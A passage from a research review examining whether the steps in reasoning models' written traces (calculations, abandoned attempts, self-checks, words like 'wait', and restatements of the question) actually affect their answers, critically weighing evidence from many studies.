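The ranking also depends on the problems. Uncertainty management ranked first on the two AIME sets, while computation ranked first on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test where the model often reaches the correct answer without any consequential step. Computation's high average rank therefore comes partly from the easiest of the three tests. Du and colleagues ran their larger models only with long reasoning turned off, so their data can't be used to tell whether calculations become less decisive as reasoning models get larger.

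In 59% of the reasoning model's incorrect responses, its chance of giving that wrong answer started low and rose gradually over many steps. In 24%, a single step accounted for at least half of the rise. Ranking steps individually gives little weight to a long series of small inferences, even when together they produce the answer.

### Calculations with no measurable effect

Zhao and colleagues provide the main evidence that substantive inference can be decorative. Most of the steps they found with a True-Thinking Score of 0.005 or less were calculations. In one example, a model that has already found the area of a quadrilateral recalculates it by splitting the shape into two triangles. It correctly calculates their areas as 1.5 and 4.5, adds them to get 6, and notes that this matches its earlier result.

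However, if calculations make up most of the trace, they would account for most low-scoring steps even without being more likely than other steps to be decorative. Calculations probably do make up most of the trace under Zhao and colleagues' sorting rules. The rules first pick out some other types by wording, such as checks that contain "verify" or restatements that contain "therefore". A remaining step can count as a calculation if it contains digits, fractions or mathematical operators. In the published part of the 66666 trace, 55 of the 74 sentences contain a digit, although GPT-4o labelled only 24 as computation. Some of the 55 would go to other categories because of their wording, but the plan to "multiply by 4" would probably count as a calculation, and the rules have no general category for plans.

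The quantity of interest is the share of calculations that are decorative:

P(decorative | calculation) = P(calculation | decorative) × P(decorative) / P(calculation).

Zhao and colleagues report that nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps are decorative, but they don't report what share of all steps are calculations. Without that figure, their result doesn't show that calculations are especially likely to be decorative. If calculations made up 70% of all steps and 70% of decorative ones, for example, they would be decorative about 60% of the time, the same rate as other steps. Still, if calculations make up at least half of this model's decorative steps, then decorative calculations are at least about 30% of all steps. Calculations can't outnumber all steps, so at least about 30% of them must be decorative.

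That floor depends on the score being right about each step, and it may be wrong about calculations. Zhao and colleagues test a step by shifting its numbers by up to 3. In the 66666 problem, changing 419,430 to 419,433 makes no difference, because every number from 262,144 to 524,287 has 19 binary digits. A model that relied entirely on this result would still answer 19, so the step would look decorative. The problem is worst for large intermediate values and for questions that depend only on a number's rough size. In many school competition problems, by contrast, shifting an intermediate value by 1 changes the answer.

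Comparisons between categories have a similar weakness, because calculations mostly have their numbers changed, while purely verbal plans are deleted.

### Errors that never reach the answer

Some inferences are wrong, and following them forward shows how much of the written reasoning feeds into an answer. Lee and colleagues had a Gemini model judge the reasoning steps in traces on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They then used the ReasoningFlow graphs to see whether each erroneous step led to an answer. For the three reasoning models they studied, the results were:

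| What happened to the erroneous step | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| It did not connect to a final answer | 79.6% |
| It fed into a correct answer | 6.0% |
| It fed into an incorrect answer | 14.4% |

Most of the errors that the judge flagged are real. Lee and colleagues checked 153 of them by hand and found that 61.4% were clearly errors, 19.0% were partly errors and 19.6% were not errors. This check can't reveal errors that the judge missed.

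The connections between steps are less certain, because the automatic labels are least reliable there, and a missing link can make it look as if no later step used an error. Even a perfect graph would show only how the steps in the text are connected, not what the model used.

An error that feeds into a correct answer has two possible explanations. The error may be harmless, as it would be if the model wrote 419,433 and still concluded that the number has 19 binary digits. Or the model may have found the answer some other way, in which case the faulty derivation is narration. About three in ten of the errors that connect to an answer lead to a correct one, so at least one of these explanations must be fairly common.

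Lee and colleagues see both the unused errors and the harmless ones as evidence that reasoning models handle errors unfaithfully. That seems too harsh a reading of the unused errors. They occur especially when a model abandons an approach before it produces an answer, and a careful person would also leave a failed attempt out of the final argument.

### Whether an abandoned attempt is narration

An attempt can help even if the final derivation uses none of its numbers. Suppose a model working on the 66666 problem first tries to write out all the binary digits, fails, and switches to decimal. The derivation of 19 would use nothing from the failed attempt, but without it the model might have stayed with 20. The attempt would be deliberation because it changed what the model did next.

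Dead ends are sometimes part of the method. A model may assume one possible value, follow it to a contradiction and move on to the next. If a problem has four possible cases and the model rules out three, its answer depends on having ruled them out. In the 1,260 graphs, Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns typical of proof by contradiction and 2,514 typical of going through alternatives one at a time.

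Li and colleagues offer some evidence on when exploration pays off. Exploration in ThinkARM is marked by tentative words like "maybe" and "suspect", whereas plans use more decisive ones like "calculate". They took 500 traces from five open reasoning models and fitted a statistical model that predicts whether the answer is correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x)).

Here x lists the features of a trace, including its length, the share of tokens in each episode, and how often each episode follows each other one. The weights w show how strongly each feature is associated with a correct answer, and the fitting method sets many of them to zero. These are the strongest weights that involve exploration:

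| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Exploration followed by monitoring | +0.41 |
| Exploration followed by analysis | +0.31 |
| Exploration followed by a stated answer | −0.41 |
| Exploration followed by verification | −0.45 |
| Share of exploration in the trace | −0.54 |

Li and colleagues conclude that correct solutions tend to follow exploration with a remark on how the work is going or with fresh analysis, while incorrect ones go on calculating or answer too soon. The feature weights support the claim about answering too soon. The claim about calculating has less support, because exploration followed by implementation is not among the ten strongest features in either direction. Li and colleagues interpret the negative weight for verification as a sign that the model checked an idea before working it out.

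Hard problems lead to both more exploration and more wrong answers, so the large negative weight for exploration overall doesn't show that exploring does harm. The only features that might partly adjust for difficulty are those of the trace itself, such as its length. The 500 traces also cover only 100 problems, so they are not independent. What follows exploration is somewhat more informative, but here too the causation could be reversed. A model that has found a promising idea has something to analyse, while one that is stuck may only be able to guess.

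A more direct test would be to delete an abandoned attempt and let the model continue many times from that point. If it found the successful method just as often without the attempt, the attempt was probably narration. If it more often settled on a wrong answer or repeated the failed approach, the attempt had contributed to the reasoning.

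## Backtracking and checking

Abandoning an attempt is one of several ways in which models go back over their own work. Researchers often call all of them reflection, but some are much more likely than others to change the answer:

- The model may abandon a line of reasoning and try another. It does this in the 66666 trace when it turns from counting digits to converting the number to decimal.
- It may correct a single step. In a chemistry trace that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the model first gives the mass of a group of atoms as 31 and then recalculates it as 45.
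- It may re-check an answer it already has, for example by repeating the calculation.
- It may announce a check and not carry it out. "Let me verify this", followed at once by the final answer, would be an example.

ReasoningFlow's edges can distinguish these cases. For example, if a "verify" edge leads to a plan but no "execute" edge follows, the model announced a check without carrying it out. The counts below don't separate out these announcements, so it is unclear how common they are.

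### Checks on a finished answer

The best evidence that much checking is for show comes from text that follows a stated answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and people checked a sample of 426 marks and judged 94% of them correct. The text between consecutive candidate answers counts as a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if both answers are right or if the model repeats the same wrong answer, and corrective if a right answer replaces a wrong one.

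More than 90% of reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and the share that corrected one was mostly below 2%. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen and colleagues found even less benefit. They examined the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, write after an initial answer. DeepSeek-R1 turned only five failed answers into correct ones, and in all five it changed only the formatting. QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong. In most cases the models largely repeated their earlier reasoning.

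However, a confirmatory check isn't necessarily an idle one. Most first answers on these tests are right, and a sound check of a right answer should confirm it. The more useful figure is the share of wrong answers that the model goes on to correct. One of Kang and colleagues' other experiments allows an estimate. They trained a small detector to recognise candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. The last column of the table is calculated from their results as

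share of errors removed = (full accuracy − accuracy at first answer) / (100 − accuracy at first answer).

| Test | Accuracy when stopped at first answer, % | Accuracy with full trace, % | Errors removed by continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0 | 93.0 | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9 | 80.2 | 14% |
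| Average | 80.9 | 84.7 | 20% |

These are probably overestimates. If the detector mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, it stops the model too early, and the lost accuracy is counted in the table as a gain from checking. The average gain of 3.8 points is also slightly above the largest gain Kang and colleagues found for any model, 3.5 points, when they compared first and final answers within complete traces. The MATH-500 figure depends on only 15 problems. Even so, Qwen3-8B seems to correct a noticeable minority of its wrong first answers.

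This is compatible with a tiny share of corrective reflections, because a trace usually contains several reflections. The 100 traces in the human check had an average of 4.3 candidate answers. In smaller models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, the answer after a wrong one was right about 4% to 6% of the time. At a rate of 5%, three reflections would correct about 14% of wrong answers. If 30% of the candidate answers were wrong, the same rate would make only 1.5% of all reflections corrective.

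Fine-tuning models on examples of successful correction did not make them better at correcting their own answers. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces for the same 6,000 problems and varied the share of traces in which the original model had corrected a wrong answer. The chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one stayed about the same whether that share was 0% or 100%.

### Asking for better reflection

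The models may be able to correct more errors than they do. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and gave the model instructions and examples for fuller reflection, which included explaining the cause of an error, considering what would have happened otherwise and changing strategy. The models then corrected 43 of the 62 answers.

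But the researchers chose only wrong answers, and asking a model to explain what went wrong implies that its answer was wrong. The experiment shows that the models could solve many of these problems on a further attempt with guidance. It is weaker evidence about whether they could have noticed the errors themselves. Giving the same instructions after right answers would show how many right answers the models abandon.

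Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, had eight models write trick questions for a psychological test. When an item failed, the model had to explain the failure and try again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because the researchers added successful second attempts to the items that had already passed. Of the 120 initial failures they sorted by type, 97 were followed by another failure of the same type. For example, a model might copy an existing question, explain that it had copied, and copy again. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better. The models reflected between attempts rather than within a trace, but the result gives reason not to assume that a model that describes a fault will avoid it.

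### Corrections along the way

Most of the evidence that checking is real comes from checks that models make before they finish a solution. Lee and colleagues define local verification as noticing a possible error mid-reasoning and dealing with it within the next few steps. They counted 19.1 local checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of the final answer. By this count, studies of finished answers cover only about a quarter of all checks.

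In local checks where the model explicitly corrected an earlier step, a Gemini model judged 64% of the original steps to be correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. The replacements also fed into a correct final answer more often, 20% of the time compared with 5% for the original steps.

The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that replaces a step will normally build on the replacement, so later steps are unlikely to depend on the original. The connections between steps are also the least reliable part of the graphs. The rise from 64% to 84% doesn't have these problems. If models rewrote steps only for show, the new versions should be no more accurate than the old ones.

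Oddly, the judge rated nearly two thirds of the "corrected" steps as correct before the change. This may be because it saw each step only with the earlier steps it builds on, so a step could follow correctly from a false premise and still need replacing. Models may also replace some good steps.

Chen and colleagues give an example of a correction that clearly has content. DeepSeek-R1 calculates a triangle's area as 81 from coordinates in the diagram's code, but the problem gives an area of 288 for part of that triangle. The model identifies the contradiction, concludes that the coordinates are only for drawing, and starts again without them. Chen and colleagues found such diagnoses to be rare. More often, the model restarts without identifying why the previous attempt failed.

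### Turning points and internal confidence

If expressions of doubt are genuine, they should be more common when the model is unsure internally. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label three kinds of turning point in DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux. They compared the 215 traces in which their probe was confident throughout with the other 307. The table gives the number of turning points per step.

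| Turning point | Consistently confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Sudden realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 |

Turning points were thus a little more than twice as common per step in the less confident traces. This supports a link between doubt in the text and doubt inside the model, but a much weaker one than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, turning points appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. If all traces were equally long, about a quarter of the turning points would be in the consistently confident ones.

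Question difficulty could also produce this pattern. A hard question might make the model less confident and also lead it to express more doubt, even if writing those doubts had no effect on its answer.

A closer link in time would be better evidence. Boppana and colleagues recorded a shift whenever the probability of the probe's leading answer changed by 20% between two steps, and tested whether turning points tended to occur within ten steps of a shift. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere, which suggests that the internal change came first and the model then wrote about it. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, turning points tended to come before shifts. The results also depended heavily on the window length and the threshold for a shift. The timing therefore doesn't establish whether the written doubt causes the internal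 change, reports it or does neither.

### "Aha moments"

DeepSeek's "aha moment" is a turning point at which a model appears to realise that its approach is wrong and finds a better one. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, turned this idea into a test that can be applied during training. A model has an aha moment on question q at training checkpoint k if three conditions hold:

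1. Pᵢ(correct | q) < δ₁ at every earlier checkpoint i, so the model has consistently failed on the question.
2. Pᵢ(shift | q) < δ₂ at every earlier checkpoint i, so it has rarely changed strategy on it.
3. Pₖ(correct | q, shift) − Pₖ(correct | q) > δ₃, so traces with a change of strategy now do better than traces overall.

The δs are thresholds that the researchers choose. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, and used GPT-4o to look for changes of strategy in more than a million traces on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. About 6.3% of the traces contained a change of strategy, and these were generally less accurate than the others. Cases that met all three conditions were extremely rare.

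d'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that such shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a means of self-correction. The lower accuracy alone doesn't show that changing strategy is harmful, since models may change strategy mostly when they are already failing. These are also weak models by current standards. The one they used most solved only 35% of MATH-500 after training.

They also tried to trigger reconsideration from outside by having the model try again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. When the first attempt showed high uncertainty, meaning that the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens, this improved accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 percentage points, with smaller gains on the other tasks. Some of the gain might come from having a second attempt, but the result suggests that reconsidering can help when something reliable triggers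 it.

Newer models do correct themselves, though not often. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters encode a word or phrase. A solver often has to reinterpret a clue, so these puzzles should favour aha moments. The models had 0.53 aha moments per puzzle, compared with 0.32 per problem on AIME 2024 and 0.03 on MATH-500.

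The table compares the first and last answers within each trace for six models whose recorded traces average more than 1,300 characters. For some of the other models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol with about 105 characters per puzzle, the visible text is too short to be a full reasoning trace.

| Model | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers spoiled | Net gain in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
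| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22.8% | 5.9% | 8.4 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 15.8% | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 5.3% | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.9% | 4.3% | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.1% | 5.7% | 1.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 3.9% | 11.1% | 2.3 |

The net gain depends on how many first answers were wrong to begin with:

gain = (1 − I) × R − I × D,

where I is the share of first answers that were right, R is the share of wrong ones corrected and D is the share of right ones spoiled. MiniMax M3 spoils right answers at almost three times the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. It still comes out ahead because only 10.5% of its first answers were right, which gives 0.895 × 3.9 − 0.105 × 11.1 ≈ 2.3 points. Doubao gains little despite a good correction rate because 85.6% of its first answers were right. These figures cover only traces with both a first and a last answer to compare, and for Doubao this is an unusually successful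 subset, since it solved only 41.2% of all the puzzles.

Depending on the model, between 32.7% and 66.9% of traces in which the model explicitly detected a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Not all of these are failures, because a model can examine a conflict and rightly keep its answer. A clearer failure is to find a better interpretation and then drop it. Doubao had the highest rate, dropping 653 of the 1,084 better interpretations it found (60.2%), and GPT-5.5 had the lowest, at 7.7%.

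Guo and colleagues also had models continue from the point where they detected a conflict, with and without their earlier reasoning. Without the earlier reasoning, the models were significantly less likely to stay with a wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to find the right one. The earlier reasoning apparently helps keep models on a wrong answer, which might explain why checks that repeat the same reasoning seldom correct the error.

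### Backtracking inside the model

Two studies of internal activations suggest that backtracking, marked by words like "wait", is more than a stylistic habit learned in training.

In a steering experiment, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) takes a direction from the activations of a base model, which has had no reasoning training, and adds it to the activations of the reasoning model built on it. This makes the reasoning model backtrack more. When the researchers converted the direction into token probabilities, words associated with backtracking did not stand out. Directions from later layers did raise the probability of such words but were less effective at causing backtracking. The effective direction therefore seems to represent something more abstract than a preference for those words, something the base model already had and reasoning training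 put to use.

The experiment measured backtracking by how often the model wrote words such as "Wait". The results are good evidence of what triggers those words, but they don't show that the model then changed its approach or got more answers right. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites related work that found attention heads associated with verification and backtracking and used them to steer a model's reasoning.

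Models can also change their answers without writing about it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a model that reasons through internal steps instead of text. The study counted backtracking when one answer led for at least three steps, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened on 32% of questions, and accuracy was 34% higher on those than on the rest. In 72% of cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option worded most like the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model seems to start with a superficial match and then move away from it, although the new answer was right only 52% of the time.

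This setting has no reader to impress, so at least some backtracking must come from the process of finding an answer. A model that writes text could still backtrack internally and describe it only afterwards, or write the same words without backtracking at all.

### Where the check falls and what it finds

Separating checks by when they occur resolves much of the apparent conflict. Before the model has settled on an answer, a correction can change everything that follows. Afterwards, the model is usually checking either a right answer or a wrong one whose supporting argument is still in the text. This fits Bogdan and colleagues' finding that expressions of uncertainty affect the answer more than self-checks, which tend to come later.

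However, the first written answer is only a rough sign that the model's answer is settled. In the 66666 trace, the model has already reached 20 when it proposes converting to decimal. Kang and colleagues' method would count the text from that proposal to the later answer of 19 as corrective reflection, but 20 was still open to revision. The model's later recheck of the conversion looks much more like confirmatory reflection.

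Timing doesn't fully explain a check's effect either. Du and colleagues' geometry trace contains two similar self-checks. The one at step 220 had no effect, while the one at step 305 raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. The outcome was probably still open at step 220 too, given how low the chance was just before step 305. The main difference seems to be that the second check found an actual error, a wrong sign in the point's position. We can't tell from a sentence announcing a check whether there is an error to find.

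Resampling can also hide how much a model's habit of checking contributes, which affects one of Du and colleagues' broader conclusions. When they turned on Qwen3-1.7B's long reasoning mode, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly at every step, including the first, rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began responding. But they estimated the likelihood at each step by letting the model continue to the end, with all its later checks and corrections. A model that starts with no idea of the answer but reliably fixes its mistakes would produce the same result. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations only by preventing the model from checking anything for the rest of the trace.

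## Self-talk and restatement

Self-talk and restatement are the parts of a trace that look most like narration, because neither adds new content about the problem. Several groups have tried to stop models from writing words like "wait", which is easier than stopping them from checking their work. They found that models can often do without these words, although the words carry information about the reasoning. Few researchers have tested restatement directly.

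Self-talk includes bare interjections ("Hmm"), expressions of doubt ("I am not sure") and judgements on an earlier step ("That is wrong"). An interjection makes no claim, an expression of doubt describes the model's own state, and a judgement makes a claim about the reasoning that a reader can check. ReasoningFlow groups all of these under reflection. Lee and colleagues tell annotators to use this label only if the trace would be logically complete without the remark. Such a remark may still change what the model writes next.

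### Suppressing "wait"

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, prevented models from writing words associated with reflection. Their method, NoWait, works as follows:

1. They collected frequent words from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. The published list has 17, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check", "maybe" and "again".
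2. For each model, they found every token that contains one of these words and removed accidental matches, such as "Ohio" for "oh".
3. During generation, they gave these tokens such a low score that the model almost never chose them.

The table shows the results for three models on competition mathematics, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, normal → NoWait (%) | Tokens, normal → NoWait |
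|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AMC 2023 | 91.25 → 95.50 | 7,542 → 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.33 → 71.33 | 14,142 → 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67 → 68.00 | 15,240 → 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AMC 2023 | 90.00 → 96.00 | 6,366 → 4,524 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.00 → 69.33 | 15,161 → 11,185 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.33 → 62.67 | 16,257 → 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AMC 2023 | 97.50 → 96.67 | 6,424 → 5,560 |
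| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.33 → 83.33 | 12,720 → 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.67 → 64.44 | 14,987 → 12,930 |

Traces became 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy hardly changed. Each AIME has 30 problems, so over five runs a change of two percentage points is three answers out of 150. Some of the accuracy gains may come from the 32,768-token limit, because the researchers counted unfinished traces as wrong and shorter traces reach the limit less often. The paper's headline reductions in length, up to 51%, include models that reason about images and video. Those models usually lost some accuracy, and one lost 7.25 points on a test where its traces became 60% shorter.

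NoWait removes words that signal reflection, but some reflection remains. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B still noticed that one of its solutions was invalid and checked the final numbers against both original equations. The lost text was mostly repetition, since the normal trace derives essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment therefore shows that these models can check their work without announcing it, but it doesn't show that checking is unnecessary.

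Smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, depended more on the words. Their accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, because these models learned from another model's outputs while Qwen3-32B learned by reinforcement learning. But Qwen3-32B is also the largest model, so size could explain the difference equally well.

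*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on an even smaller model of this type, with 1.5 billion parameters. Penalising eight such words saved about 1,000 tokens per response on MATH-500 and left accuracy nearly unchanged at every difficulty level. MATH-500 is much easier than AIME, so the two results are compatible if small models need the words mainly on hard problems.

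Ding and colleagues also inserted "wait" once into each of 100 responses that didn't contain it. Over the next 20 positions, the model's probability of writing "wait" again rose about 100-fold. The starting probability was presumably tiny, but the result suggests that some of these words appear because the model has already written one, regardless of its progress on the problem. Wrong responses contained twice as many of the penalised words as correct ones, but wrong responses also tend to be longer, which weakens the evidence that the words do harm.

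### Why the same words can be informative

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. They estimated it between a model's activations at each token of the trace and its activations when it reads the correct answer. The value was low and stable at most tokens, but it jumped at 0.5% to 5% of them, depending on the model. The words the model was most likely to write at these peaks included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Suppressing these "thinking tokens" clearly lowered accuracy on mathematics tests, while suppressing the same number of other tokens made little difference.

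Both results can hold partly because the word lists differ. After filtering out punctuation and similar tokens, Qian and colleagues list 15 thinking tokens, and only five of them ("wait", "hmm", "but", "now" and "maybe") are on the NoWait list. Most of the others, such as "so", "since", "therefore" and "if", introduce ordinary inferences. A model may struggle to state an argument without them, but that is little evidence about whether it needs "hmm". Both groups also tested QwQ-32B, the model used to build the NoWait list, and its most common words at the peaks were "To", "the", "we" and "Let".

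The information is also in the activations, which the model computes before it chooses a word. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in the activations just before "wait" that make the word more or less likely. Changing these features changed how the model continued, such as by starting again, recalling knowledge or double-checking. If an experimenter blocks the word, the same internal state can still lead to a check that is worded differently. For example, when Qian and colleagues suppressed "Wait", the model sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, and accuracy occasionally rose slightly.

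Their measurements may also cover only the start of each trace. The average number of tokens analysed was between 490 and 512 for every model, which suggests a cutoff at 512. Reasoning models often open with phrases like "Okay, so I need to find", so some of the peaks may occur where the model is restating the question.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested more directly what "wait" indicates. They took the correct opening steps of a solution, made a copy with one arithmetic error, and had a model continue both. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared within two sentences in 73.7% of the cases with an error and 25.4% of the cases without one. Because most steps are correct, many "waits" would still be false alarms. If one passage in ten contained an error, only about a quarter of the "waits" would follow one.

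The same paper provides evidence that models can improve at math without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not take its place.

### Remarks and the quality of a step

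Judgements and doubts carry information too. Lee and colleagues sorted reflections by their attitude to the earlier step and compared this with a Gemini model's verdict on whether the step was correct. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the results for three reasoning models were:

| Remark about the step | Steps judged correct |
|---|---|
| Positive ("Looks good") | 78.1% |
| Uncertain ("I am not sure") | 66.2% |
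| Negative ("That is wrong") | 45.6% |

The judge didn't see the remarks, so they couldn't have influenced its verdicts. Lee and colleagues found a similar trend on debate topics, where people had rated the strength of the arguments, and concluded that the remarks are not just filler.

The link is real but imperfect, since the judge rated as correct nearly half of the steps that drew a negative remark. Problem difficulty may also explain part of the difference. Comparing steps within the same trace would rule out this explanation.

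Doubt expressed in final answers is also a weak signal of error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, yet three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedging scored 0.56 as a way of telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

None of this shows that the remarks affect the answer. A remark is informative about a step if

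P(step is correct | remark) ≠ P(step is correct),

but it affects the answer only if

P(answer | remark) ≠ P(answer | a different remark in its place).

If a model has internally detected an error and will recalculate regardless of what it writes next, "That is wrong" is informative but has no effect. A model might also write "Hmm" equally often after good and bad steps, but look for alternatives only after writing it. The word then changes the outcome even though it doesn't indicate whether the step was good.

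Researchers could test the effect of a judgement by resampling the remark after a faulty step and comparing continuations that begin with "That is wrong" with those that begin with "Looks good". Lee and colleagues didn't do this. The closest evidence is Bogdan and colleagues' finding that sentences expressing uncertainty have high counterfactual importance, but their category also includes backtracking. The case for counting expressions of doubt and judgements as deliberation is therefore stronger than the case for bare interjections, but the evidence is largely indirect.

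### What a restatement can do

Repeating the question could help a model in a mechanical way. A model processes text from left to right, so when it reads the first words of a question, it can't yet take the last ones into account. When it repeats the question in its trace, it processes each word with the whole question available. The repetition also puts the facts closer in the text to the calculations that use them.

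*Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied restatements at the start of a trace and found them in 71% to 86% of traces on GSM8K, depending on the model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs was correct in 63.8% of traces with a restatement and 57.2% of traces without one, but the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty.

They also took failed traces without a restatement, cut them in half, and had the model continue either directly or after the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:". Adding the phrase raised accuracy from 15.9% to 26.2% in the R1-trained model and from 21.3% to 29.3% in Qwen3-8B. It made no difference in a base model without reasoning training.

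However, the inserted phrase tells the model to return to the question without restating it, and may also imply that something has gone wrong. Hao and colleagues used only failed traces, so the experiment can't show how often the phrase would spoil a correct one. They also report that a related method, which brings the prompt back midway through the trace, beat inserting thinking tokens in most settings. This suggests that the question's content helps beyond the effect of the interruption.

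Hao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning models on two versions of the same GSM8K solutions, one with an opening restatement and one without. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | GSM8K, without → with restatement | MathQA, without → with restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 90.8 → 94.2 | 47.0 → 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.3 → 93.1 | 51.8 → 53.7 |
| R1-trained Llama, 8 billion | 80.5 → 78.2 | 31.4 → 34.8 |

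Restatements helped in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the two versions were about equal under more lenient scoring. This is the best direct evidence that restating a question can help a model answer it, though it covers only small models on fairly easy problems.

How restatements help is less clear. In correct traces, 14.5% of the attention from the model's middle layers went to the opening passage, compared with 11.6% in wrong traces. Attention to the original question differed by less than a percentage point. Hao and colleagues infer that the restatement keeps the model focused on the problem. But the passages they treated as restatements averaged about 219 tokens, while the restatements in their training data added only about 39. The longer passages probably include the start of the solution, so the extra attention may go to early reasoning rather than the restatement.

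A restatement might also fix one interpretation of the question, right or wrong. The opening passage made the rest of the trace more probable in both correct and wrong traces, with a slightly larger effect in wrong ones. Hao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. The doubt about what the passages contain applies here too.

There is hardly any direct evidence about summaries of earlier results that come before a new stage. Zhao and colleagues' pruning experiment didn't isolate restatements, and the original statement of any repeat they removed was still in the finished trace. A better test would delete the summary and let the model write the next stage without it.

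Models trained to write shorter traces offer a hint about which repetition is useful. In Li and colleagues' ThinkARM data, three such models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Their token counts fell by these percentages:

| Episode | L1 | ThinkPrune | Arora and Zanette's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read (repeats the problem) | 45 | 36 | 34 |
| Monitor (self-talk) | 78 | 60 | 52 |
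| Verify | 85 | 70 | 53 |
| All text | 75 | 59 | 46 |

Repetition of the problem shrank much less than the rest, while self-talk shrank slightly more. This fits the idea that one restatement is useful enough to justify its tokens, but it might also survive as an opening habit because removing it saves so few. In Li and colleagues' analysis of correctness, however, going from calculation back to reading the problem was associated with wrong answers, perhaps because models do this when they are stuck.

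### A restatement that changes the question

One of Hao and colleagues' examples shows how much can depend on a question's wording. Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones. How many different groups of two can he choose? The answer is 7, because there are six pairs of different colours and one yellow pair.

Suppose a model begins, "So Tom has six marbles, three of them yellow, and I need the number of ways to choose two." The sentence drops the word "identical" and changes "different groups" to "ways to choose", so the obvious calculation becomes 6 × 5 / 2 = 15. Every later step can follow correctly, and rechecking the arithmetic will only confirm 15. The sentence is strictly an unmarked assumption, but someone labelling thousands of sentences could easily miss the change and label it a routine restatement.

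Suppose also that the model ends on 15 in 10% of continuations from just before this sentence and in 90% from just after it. The sentence would have an advantage of 0.8 under Du and colleagues' measure. Its effect could be missed under Bogdan and colleagues' counterfactual importance, because they discard replacements that closely resemble the original. A faithful restatement differs by only a few words, so they might discard the continuations that lead to 7. The faithful version would have a small advantage, like other steps that the model usually writes anyway, even if repeating the word "identical" is what prevents the mistake.

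## How reinforcement learning changes the mix

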